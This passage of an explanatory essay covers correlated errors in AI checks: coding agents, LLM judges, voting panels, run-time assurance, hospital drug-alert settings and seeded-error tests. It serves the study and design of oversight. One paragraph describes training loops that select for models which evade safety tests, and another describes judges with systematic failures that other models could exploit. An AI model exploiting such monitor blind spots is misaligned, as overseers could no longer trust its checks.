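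Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents using 23 language models, each in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then ran on a million inputs without failing. As in the original experiment, the other 21 failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

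Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two launch conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different coding agents.

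### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on HuggingFace's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

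| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average of all pairs | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than the last column suggests. This is again the effect of difficulty, and it harms a checking layer as much as any other cause of shared mistakes.

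After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added almost 8 points on HuggingFace. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

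To see what such figures mean for a checking layer, consider a judge that works out its own answer and approves any output that matches it. This judge approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake:

share of wrong answers approved = (share that the judge also gets wrong) × (share of those on which its wrong answer is the same)

Suppose the judge also fails half of the questions the generator answered wrong. If it gives the generator's answer on 60% of those it fails, it approves 30% of the generator's mistakes. If it gave the same answer on only a third of them, it would approve about 17%. A more accurate judge can still be the better choice even if its mistakes are more like the generator's. A judge that failed only 20% of the questions, but gave the generator's answer on 80% of those, would approve 16%.

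That trade-off matters because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend using a different measure. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of this agreement. If a key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing a mistake.

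A study of generated code points the other way. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and compared which tests each program failed. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models than the weaker models' did. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, while multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. So it is unsafe to assume that more capable models will always share more mistakes, or that they will share fewer on a hospital's particular task.

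The code study also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance was 66% on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. The average overlap score rose more steeply, from 2.0 to 3.4, but part of that rise probably comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, since more tests allow a higher score.

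### Judges that score similar models higher

Language models tend to grade their own answers too highly, so organisers of model rankings often leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough, using 9 judges, 39 models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key, and the researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge.

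Simple agreement would be a poor measure of similarity, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for two models that agree only as much as their accuracy implies, and it rises towards 1 as they make more of the same mistakes. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, so the result also reflects differences in confidence between two models that choose the same answer.

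All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. But the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, with 51% against 41%. Having a larger model from the same family judge the answers, instead of the generator itself, would therefore remove only part of the bias.

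A judge can produce these results without recognising or preferring related models. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used models' multiple-choice answers in place of an answer key, so that style could play no part. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimates were often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge underestimated models stronger than itself, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A preference for familiar phrasing may add to the bias when judges read free text, but Goel and colleagues' experiment does not separate its effect from that of shared mistakes.

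For a hospital, shared mistakes are the more serious problem. The hospital could have another model rewrite each proposal to disguise the generator's style, but a judge that has no information about a dangerous drug combination will miss it however the proposal is worded.

### Panels and majority votes

Some designers use a panel of judges and block an output only if most of them flag it. The main advantage is fewer false alarms. If three judges each independently flag 5% of harmless orders, a majority flags only 0.7%.

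A majority vote reduces misses by less. Three of the similar validators from the worked example would together miss 23% of harmful orders, compared with 30% for one alone. A panel of nine would miss 20%, whereas nine independent validators would miss 10%. Every member misses the 40 hard orders, so a panel of any size misses them too.

Adding members can even make a panel worse. Eckhardt and Lee consider inputs on which 60% of programs would fail. Likewise, if 60% of judges would miss a certain kind of error, one judge misses it 60% of the time, a panel of three deciding by majority vote misses it 65% of the time, and a panel of nine 73%. A larger panel is more likely to reach the view most judges hold, so it helps only with errors that most judges would catch.

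Even when most programs get each input right, assuming that they fail independently can lead to a large underestimate of how many are needed. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. Even on the hardest of these inputs, only a tenth of the programs fail. Reaching one failure in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen because the inputs vary in difficulty.

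Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the promised benefit real voting delivers, using programs instead of judges. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, grouped the rest into threes and fives, and let each group vote on every test. They then calculated:

effectiveness = (reliability gained by voting) / (reliability that voting would gain if failures were independent)

On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Its effectiveness, the share of the possible gain it delivered, was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra programs hardly changed it.

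The AI agents in the missile experiment benefited more from voting. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound partners could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times because many programs shared a fault, and voting could not help when at least two of a group's three members were wrong on the same input.

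A panel of judges probably follows the same pattern. It can protect a hospital from one judge's odd weakness, but unanimous approval is weak evidence of safety if the judges all learned from the same approvals.

### When a second model of the same family helps

Nogueira and colleagues also tested groups in which every program came from the same model. Voting still helped, but it delivered only 27% of the possible gain with three programs and 24% with five. It helped because a language model does not write the same program each time. Some of its failures are slips that it would probably avoid on another attempt, and voting removes many of those.

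In the worked example, 20 of the first validator's 60 misses are partly a matter of luck, and a second validator of the same kind catches about 17 of those 20. A hospital can roughly estimate what share of its own judge's misses are partly luck by running the judge several times on orders it already knows are harmful. Another run could help with orders the judge catches only some of the time, but it will cost money without changing the result for orders the judge misses every time.

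A better model of the same family can help more if it is better on the hard cases. Suppose a newer version of the first validator misses only half of the hardest fifth and 6.25% of the rest, for an average of 15%. The old and new versions would both miss 10.6% of the orders, or about 21. This is more than twice the 9 orders predicted by multiplying their miss rates, but half the 42 that two old versions would miss. If the newer version had improved only on the easier 160 orders, all 40 hard ones would still get past both.

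Quality can matter as much as variety. In the code experiment, groups of five programs from a single model passed all the tests 94% of the time, compared with 91% for groups from different models. The single-model groups gained less from voting but probably started with better programs, because the strongest models had the most programs left after the basic tests. A hospital with one excellent judge should not replace it with a panel of mediocre ones just for variety.

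Differences between models also matter when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on labels written by the weaker one. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before training. A weaker model's labels can therefore be useful if they contain information the stronger model lacks.

Rewording the instructions is the easiest way to get a second opinion from a model, but it appears to be one of the least effective. Nogueira and colleagues asked their models for a plain solution, for step-by-step reasoning, and for an unconventional approach. Programs written under different instructions failed on the same tests almost as often as programs written under identical instructions. Changing the programming language reduced these shared failures slightly, and changing the model reduced them more, but even programs from different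 models had failures that were far from independent.

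## What makes a check different in kind, and whether it must be

Rewording a prompt or switching to another company's model leaves many shared mistakes in place. A hospital that wants its second check to fail on different orders needs a check that is different in kind, meaning one that relies on different information, labels or methods from the generator. The check's objective and the people who control it also matter, mainly because they influence how it changes over time.

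### Five ways a check can differ

A check may receive information that the generator lacks. If the generator reads a patient's admission notes and proposes a full dose of a blood thinner, a check that reads this morning's kidney result can catch an overdose that the notes alone would not reveal. Withholding information can also help, because a pharmacist who gives her verdict before seeing the AI's cannot simply repeat it.

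The labels may come from a source other than approvals. A hospital could use blood tests that show whether a dose was too strong, or the verdicts of specialists who reread a random sample of approved orders. A check that doesn't learn has no labels, but it still takes its standard from a source such as a drug reference.

An infusion pump with a fixed dose limit checks doses differently from a language model. It compares the programmed dose with that limit, so a persuasive explanation for the dose does not affect the result.

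Developers can also give the check a different objective. The generator's task is to propose a treatment that works, whereas an allergy check looks for one kind of harm and doesn't assess whether the antibiotic suits the infection. Likewise, a validator tuned to catch harmful orders has a different objective from one tuned to agree with the pharmacist.

Finally, checks can differ in who controls them. If a busy ward can switch off the warnings that slow it down, which warnings it keeps will depend partly on convenience. A medication-safety committee that reviews injuries to patients has more reason to keep the useful ones.

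Changing the vendor may change none of these. The new company might train its model on the same approval record, give it the same fields from the patient's chart, and tune it to agree with the same pharmacist. The product would still be a statistical model that learns from examples, and the same managers would set its threshold. A new prompt usually changes even less, since the judge keeps its training and reads the same evidence. If the prompt tells the judge to look up the latest kidney result, the judge will probably catch more, but the improvement will come from the kidney result rather than the wording.

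Some vendors do offer a real difference, such as a model trained on patient outcomes from other hospitals. Using a different model family can also help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared language models checking their own solutions, solutions from the same model family, and solutions from other families. Checking across families was often the most useful. Self-checking added little on any kind of task, partly because models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. A hospital would still learn more from asking what data a vendor's model was trained on and what input it receives than from asking who made it.

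### The argument for a different kind of check

The case for requiring a difference runs as follows:

1. A check adds safety only by stopping harmful outputs that would otherwise get through.
2. A check that shares its information and labels with the process it checks tends to miss what that process misses.
3. Training a check on approvals gives it labels from the checked process.
4. Therefore, a check that is meant to catch what the process misses must differ from it in information or labels at least.

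A check can be worth having even if it stops nothing new. A validator that copied the pharmacist perfectly could save her time by blocking the 140 orders she rejects each month before they reached her. But managers might mistake it for a second layer of safety and give her more orders to review because of it.

How much a different kind of validator helps also depends on the other checks in place. Of the 60 harmful orders that got past the first validator in the earlier example, 20 were missed partly by chance and 40 were hard for every validator of its kind. Suppose 25 of those 40 are overdoses that can be recognised only from this morning's kidney result, which the pharmacist looks up but the validator doesn't receive. The other 15 involve a drug combination that the pharmacist habitually approves by mistake. The table assumes that a second validator catches seven in eight of the orders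 it has the information and labels to recognise.

| Second validator | Luck (20) | Missing kidney result (25) | Habitual approvals (15) | Total caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same information and labels | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Also receives the kidney result | 17 | 22 | 0 | 39 |
| Learns from outcomes instead of approvals | 17 | 0 | 13 | 30 |
| Both changes | 17 | 22 | 13 | 52 |

If nobody reads the unflagged orders, adding the kidney result is more useful. If the pharmacist still reviews every order carefully, she will reject most of those 25 overdoses herself, and the outcome labels are more useful because they catch orders she would have approved.

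Checks of the same kind do catch careless errors, as the first row of the table shows, so we can say only that they tend to miss the same things. Independence is also a matter of degree, since each change in the table removes one cause of shared misses and leaves the others. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, likewise claims only that different algorithms or sensors reduce shared failures.

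A check that differs only in method is a harder case for the conclusion. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram. The generator has both numbers right but proposes 2,700 mg instead of 270 mg. A calculator catches the mistake using the same information, without having learned from any labels. The conclusion holds only if "labels" covers any standard of correctness that doesn't come from approvals, including the rules of arithmetic. If "labels" means something narrower, the conclusion is false, because a new method can be enough to catch a calculation error.

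The claim about approvals can also seem too strong. A pharmacist who works independently and has the information she needs gives good labels that depend only loosely on the process being checked, though her habitual mistakes still enter the record as approvals.

A check can be useful without differing in kind from the process it checks. But to catch errors that the process systematically misses, it needs different information or a different standard. These are the errors that a validator learns to pass when it is trained on approvals.

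A check that never learns from approvals can still become less useful if developers keep adjusting the generator until it passes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching AI models that pursue unintended goals, proposes many largely independent tests. If one raises a warning, developers look for the cause, change the training and try again. The essay acknowledges that each round selects somewhat for models that evade the tests, so a model that finally passes may simply be good at evading them. It suggests, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that developers with many excellent, varied tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, while with two or three tests even a handful of rounds could end in failure.

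Variety matters because adding checks helps only if their blind spots differ. Suppose a hospital tries new versions of its generator until one passes a check. Nine in ten versions have a serious fault, and the check passes 30% of the faulty versions and all of the sound ones. Of every 100 versions, 27 faulty ones and 10 sound ones would pass, so the version the hospital uses has a 73% chance of being faulty. If a version had to pass six independent checks of the same quality, that chance would fall below 1%, but if all six had identical blind spots, it would still be 73%.

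### When checking is easier than producing

Checking can be easier than producing, which is another reason to doubt that a check must differ in kind. A generator has to find a good treatment among thousands of possibilities, while a check may only have to confirm that two drugs don't interact. Because its task is simpler, the check might succeed with the same information and labels as the generator.

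Engineers use this difference in difficulty in run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor limits what a complex controller can do while it is operating. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses which controller is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safety controller needn't match the complex controller's abilities. On a plane, for example, it only has to prevent a crash.

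One way to make the decision, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), is to ask what would happen if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more control interval and the safety controller took over from then on. Written as a rule:

accept command *u* in state *x* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*

Here *f* predicts the state at the end of the interval, and *R* is the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system safe. If the system starts in *R*, every accepted command leaves it in *R*. If the decision module rejects a command, the safety controller takes over while the system is still in *R*. The system therefore stays safe whatever commands the complex controller issues, and engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

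Suppose an AI system adjusts a sedative infusion every five minutes, and the safety controller's only action is to stop the pump. The drug's effect must stay below 10 on some scale. It is now 8, and the proposed rate would raise it to 9.5 by the next adjustment. Because the drug takes time to act, the effect would keep rising to 10.4 even if the pump stopped then. The decision module therefore refuses the new rate and stops the pump now. A check that tested only whether the effect would be below 10 at the next adjustment would have allowed the new rate.

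According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The older design keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand.

The backup doesn't always have to be simple or verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One puts the burden of proof on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other assumes nothing about the backup controller, because the system can always return to the last path it calculated to be safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues took the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) and proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks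 controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. So a backup of the same kind as the main controller can be acceptable if the check works out the consequences of each command.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It points out that developers judge model-based checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures that another model could exploit. In the paper's protocol, a model can serve as the checker only if its chance of accepting a false claim stays below a known limit, whatever strategy the other model uses. A medical judge's good average catch rate does not guarantee that it meets this condition.

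Run-time assurance depends on strict conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. The predictions must also be accurate. A monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the complex controller may approve a dangerous command. Most medication orders don't meet these conditions. No equation reliably predicts whether a particular patient will bleed, and refusing an order isn't always safe, since a patient who goes without a blood thinner may have a stroke.

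Checking is therefore easier only when someone can say precisely what counts as safe. That definition comes from outside the approval record, so run-time assurance supports the argument for a different kind of check more than it undermines it. Without one, a judge may have to solve much of the same problem as the generator. Even an easy check cannot find an overdose that depends on the kidney result if the validator never receives that result.

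### A validator and a test with the same rules

*Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems* (Dang and Gao, 2026) describes an AI assistant for cars that separates proposing actions from checking them. Several language-model agents read a driver's request along with data on fatigue, battery charge and mechanical faults. They propose actions such as issuing a warning or navigating to a rest area, but they don't steer or brake. A validator made of fixed rules then removes forbidden actions, such as clearing a fault code, and adds any missing required warnings.

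The complete system met every safety requirement 85% of the time on 100 scenarios, each worded in three ways, compared with 57% without the validator.

Two experts had prepared the scoring key without seeing any system's outputs, and the validator had no access to the key. But the key and the validator used the same specification, which listed the possible actions and the rules for which were required or forbidden. Dang and Gao say the result therefore measures compliance with that specification, not safety by an outside standard. If the specification didn't require a warning when a tyre was losing pressure, the validator wouldn't add one, the key wouldn't include one, and the system would still get full marks.

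The experts' work still made the test more than a formality. On their first pass, they listed exactly the same required actions in only 67% of the full set of 150 scenarios, so applying the rules took judgement and the validator could have misapplied them. But nobody asked the experts to validate the rules themselves, and shared labels can hide errors from a test just as they can from a check. A hospital would have the same problem if it tested a dose validator against the drug table that the validator used. If the table listed an outdated maximum, the validator and the test would both be wrong in the same way.

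The evidence on unsafe actions is weaker. The complete system took none on 105 inputs designed to give it the opportunity, while a similar system without the validator and some other components took 11. Those inputs came from only 35 scenarios, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.0625). With the exact test the researchers used, that value means the two systems differed in only five scenarios, which is too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if every difference favours the same system.

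The validator also couldn't help when the agents returned nothing usable. For those cases, Dang and Gao added a fallback that chose actions by local rules. It recovered all 21 inputs with a timeout or a failed connection to the model, and half of the 24 with an unavailable agent or garbled output. It recovered none of the other 45, which included conflicts between agents and contradictory data. Some of those 45 had their own handling rules, but the fallback was supposed to cover others.

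### Rules that catch only the obvious

Fixed rules can be very reliable when they reject something and still miss most errors, as a small simulation of citation checking shows. The checker started each citation at 100 points and subtracted points for the source's age, features of its web domain, presence on a list of problem sites, or suspicious wording. It rejected citations that scored too low.

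In a run with 100 genuine citations, the checker accepted every one. In another run, with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones, it rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so it caught 37% of the fabrications with no false alarms. A rejection was therefore conclusive. But 33 of the 81 citations it accepted were fabricated, so an acceptance only lowered the chance that a citation was fabricated from 52% to 41%.

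The rules work differently from a language model, but that difference may not have added much. Most of the rejected citations had conspicuous signs, such as a dubious domain or the vocabulary of conspiracy theories, and a language model would probably have caught many of them too, though the simulation didn't include one for comparison. Fabricated health claims without those signs often passed.

All the rules checked features of the citation that a forger can choose, such as its date and wording. Looking up its identifier in a registry, or searching for the quoted passage in the original document, would use information from outside the citation. These checks are just as mechanical and would probably catch many more fabrications. They still couldn't determine whether a genuine source supports the claim that cites it, which requires judgement.

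The results are preliminary. The designer wrote the fabricated entries by hand, and they differed in age from the genuine ones, which may have affected the scores. Even so, mistakes made by rules are clearly much easier to trace than those made by a language model. The log shows which penalties applied to each accepted fabrication, so a developer can see that no rule covered it and write one.

### Dose limits at the bedside

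Hospitals already use a simple fixed check in infusion pumps. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in an intensive care unit for newborns between 2014 and 2016. The pumps had soft limits, which a nurse could override, and hard limits, which forced the nurse to cancel.

The hard maximum limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these and found that 15 were genuine discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill its tubing. If the sample is typical, about 120 of the 160 were real errors, though with only 20 reviewed, the number could be from about 80 to 145. Some of those errors might have been caught before they did harm, but the chance was small because administration is the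 last step before the drug reaches the patient.

A hard limit can't become more lenient when nurses tire of it, but its coverage has gaps. Only 60% of the drugs and fluids in the pumps' library had a hard maximum. Nurses also started 13% of infusions in a basic mode that bypassed the library, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they used. Even a dose below the maximum can be too high for a baby whose kidneys are failing.

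The soft limits produced 10,168 warnings about high doses, and nurses overrode 79% of them. In the remaining 2,093 cases, they changed or cancelled the infusion. A hospital that judged the limits by the majority response would loosen them and could lose many of those corrections. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a better way to choose the settings, using known errors as the standard instead of what nurses had accepted. The researchers turned reports of past errors in a newborn unit into test cases, such as infusions at two, five and ten times the right rate. They then set the soft limits by a formula from the literature and tried them on two imaginary babies.

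### How a fixed rule can be captured through its settings

When a hospital switches off the warnings its staff override most often, it is fitting its fixed rules to approvals, as in the earlier example of two rules. Frequent overrides put strong pressure on hospitals to do this.

*Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) studied this pressure in a hospital that used the Dutch drug database. In one month, clinicians there overrode 86 different warnings about drug interactions. The researchers took the 24 warnings that accounted for 72% of those overrides and asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists whether the hospital could safely switch each one off. The more often clinicians had overridden a warning, the more respondents wanted to switch it off. The respondents did not agree unanimously on any warning, and at most 13 of the 24 respondents supported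 switching one off.

Their reasons help explain the disagreement. Some said they already knew about the interaction or monitored patients for its effects. A heart specialist who checks a patient's blood every day may have no use for a warning that a surgeon on another ward needs. If the hospital switches it off for everyone because specialists keep overriding it, the surgeon loses it too. Setting 86 switches to match the overrides is much like training a classifier with 86 adjustable parameters on an approval record.

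Many overrides are also mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction warnings most often in a group of primary care practices. Reviewers considered 338 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 included drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. These clinicians may have made more mistakes than their colleagues, but a hospital's override count is also weighted toward the people who override most. Across the practices, clinicians accepted 40% of all warnings, and switching a warning off also removes it for those who would have heeded it.

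Models that predict doctors' responses to warnings, like the Taiwanese one described earlier, can do this fitting automatically if hospitals let them decide which warnings to hide. The fixed rules would not change, but nobody would see the warnings the model hid. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, such systems have shown promise in single-hospital studies.

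Settings can greatly change what a set of rules catches. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, tested a widely used set of drug-safety rules with every warning switched on. The rules detected 94% of the unsafe orders in a standard test with imaginary patients. In the 358 hospitals that used the same product between 2017 and 2019, the yearly average score was between 61% and 69%. For each type of unsafe order, some hospitals scored 0% in 2018. Co and colleagues take this to mean that those hospitals had turned off some warnings or that the warnings weren't working as intended. Differences between the companies that supplied the hospitals' record systems explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

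The study doesn't show how many of these settings hospitals chose because of overrides, so it can't show how common capture is. Some of the gap has other causes. Many hospitals struggle to keep a patient's pregnancy status up to date, and a warning about harm to a fetus can't appear without it. Local changes can also make the rules safer. On orders for drugs given by the wrong route, the fully enabled product scored 50% and the hospitals averaged 95%. Some hospitals had removed dangerous routes from the ordering menu. Two of the study's five authors work for the product's maker, which has an interest in blaming the settings. But preliminary results from two hospital groups, each with a single record system and a single set of rules, support the study's finding. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one group and from 26% to 89% in the other.

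A sensible setting can also silence a rule without overrides. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation whose system warned doctors when a patient was receiving two blood thinners. To avoid pointless warnings, someone had set it to ignore duplicates given by different routes, which makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet. So it gave no warning when a patient already taking an oral blood thinner was prescribed an injected one. This isn't capture, because nobody fitted the setting to approvals, and the organisation could fix it by making the exception drug by drug.

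## How to test for capture and repair it

The organisation whose system ignored duplicate blood thinners could have found the fault only by noticing that a warning was missing. Likewise, when a captured validator approves a harmful order, nobody sees an alert, and the hospital's routine reports record the order as a success.

### Reports that improve while the validator gets worse

Suppose a hospital retrains its validator on approvals for a year. The catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. The pharmacist upholds 90% of correct flags, dismisses every false alarm, and finds 2% of the harmful orders that the validator misses. As before, 200 of the 10,000 monthly orders are harmful.

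| Monthly figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the validator approves | 94% | 97% |
| Agreement between validator and pharmacist | 95% | 98% |
| Alerts | 630 | 266 |
| Alerts the pharmacist upholds | 20% | 24% |
| Harmful orders the validator catches | 140 | 70 |
| Harmful orders that reach the wards | 73 | 134 |

The hospital can read the first four rows from its own records, and they all look like progress. Doctors get fewer interruptions, and a larger share of the alerts leads to a change. The last two rows show that the validator has got much worse, but the hospital can fill them in only by finding out which approved orders were harmful.

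Agreement rises because nearly all the disagreements were about false alarms, and retraining removed most of the false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the original validator would still catch about 55%, so 20 points of the fall in the catch rate come from a reduced ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, and the rest comes from leniency.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known harmful case that testers insert to see whether the check stops it. A hospital might write 100 dangerous orders for fictitious patients, mix them with real orders, and make sure the pharmacy cannot dispense the fake ones.

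If the validator stops 50 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 40% to 60%, which is enough to show a fall from 70%. If it stops 60, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the hospital can't be confident that anything has changed. The hospital would need about 400 seeds to narrow that interval to between 55% and 65%. Even if the validator stops all 100, its true miss rate could be about 3%, because a validator with that miss rate still has about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

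The results are much less precise for any one kind of error. If the hospital spreads 100 seeds evenly over ten kinds of error and the validator stops five of the ten seeds of one kind, its catch rate for that kind could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Capture tends to affect the errors that reviewers habitually miss, so the hospital should use more seeds for those errors, such as overdoses in patients whose kidneys have recently got worse. It also needs harmless seeds, because a validator that blocks everything would stop every seeded error.

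Testers can send the seeded errors through the validator alone, or let them continue to the pharmacist to test the whole process. Neither test can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to seed, or how many harmful orders the generator produces.

### Dangerous orders for imaginary patients

American hospitals already test their prescribing systems with seeded errors, through a voluntary survey by the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation. Staff enter fictitious patients into the hospital's live record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes every warning that appears. Experts took almost all the dangerous orders from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless control orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them or take longer than six hours to finish.

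*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals. The average share of dangerous orders that set off a warning or a block rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, hospitals' systems caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

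Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, according to Co and colleagues. Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders so that none can prepare for particular questions. Co and colleagues tested a set of drug-safety rules with every warning switched on, and the rules caught all the orders that could kill a patient. Hospitals using the same rules caught an average of 81% of these orders in 2018.

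Higher scores seem to go with less real harm. Classen and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score, though hospitals with better software may also be safer in other ways. One weakness of the test as a measure of everyday safety is that the staff who take it know the orders are fake and record the results themselves. It also checks only whether a warning appears, not whether a busy doctor would heed it. An annual test may be enough for fixed rules that rarely change, but a trained validator needs a test after every retraining.

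### Seeds for AI judges

Researchers have begun to build similar tests for language models that act as judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that seeds errors into records of an AI agent's work. One model plans a series of edits, another rewrites the agent's messages so that the agent breaks the rules, and human reviewers check the result. In the researchers' own trial, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 seeded records, so the software couldn't yet seed this kind of error well by itself.

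Three of the four judges caught 14 of the 16 violations (87.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 (69%). With so few cases, the confidence intervals, 62% to 98% for the three and 41% to 89% for Opus, are too wide to tell which judge is best. The team also edited 16 records so that the agent complied with the rules. Opus judged 15 of these correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four. No judge was reliable across all four sets of tasks in the study. Dev and colleagues add that agreement with human raters on a small sample gives limited assurance about how a judge will respond when the wording or layout changes.

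Simple edits are an easier way to create seeded errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five that work in any language: cutting off the end of a text, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, deleting names, and repeating sentences. Repetition makes the text longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. But a hospital could not rely on these edits alone. Changing a dose from 270 mg to 271 mg does no harm, and changing it to 27,000 mg produces an error that almost any check would catch.

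Another approach is to damage the judge's evidence and see whether its verdicts change. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) gradually adds random noise to a judge's inputs. On most tasks that used tables of data, the judges' performance did not fall significantly as the noise increased, which the paper treats as a warning sign. A hospital could try this by swapping kidney results between patients in a set of stored orders. If the validator's verdicts on drugs that depend on kidney function stay the same, it may be relying on something else, such as which doctor wrote the order.

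Sometimes an AI checker never receives the evidence it is supposed to review. *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that reads release notes before Mikhalev updates his software. For 34 of 100 packages, it would have looked for the notes in a place that did not exist and returned a verdict anyway. The reviews did mention the missing notes, but only at the end, below a headline verdict that the update needed attention. Mikhalev found the problem by checking the reviewer's sources one by one. This is one engineer's account of his own system, but checking the sources takes little effort and is worth doing before blaming capture.

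The results of seeding can also correct other figures. Many developers use a judge's verdicts as if they were the truth, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes taking the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate into account instead. In its simplest form, the correction is:

harmful share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a validator has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it flags 6.3% of orders, then 2% of orders are harmful. This calculation needs up-to-date rates. If the catch rate fell to 35% without anyone noticing, the validator would flag 5.6% of orders, and the formula with the old rates would give 0.9%. The hospital would think its generator was making half as many errors, when its validator was missing more of them.

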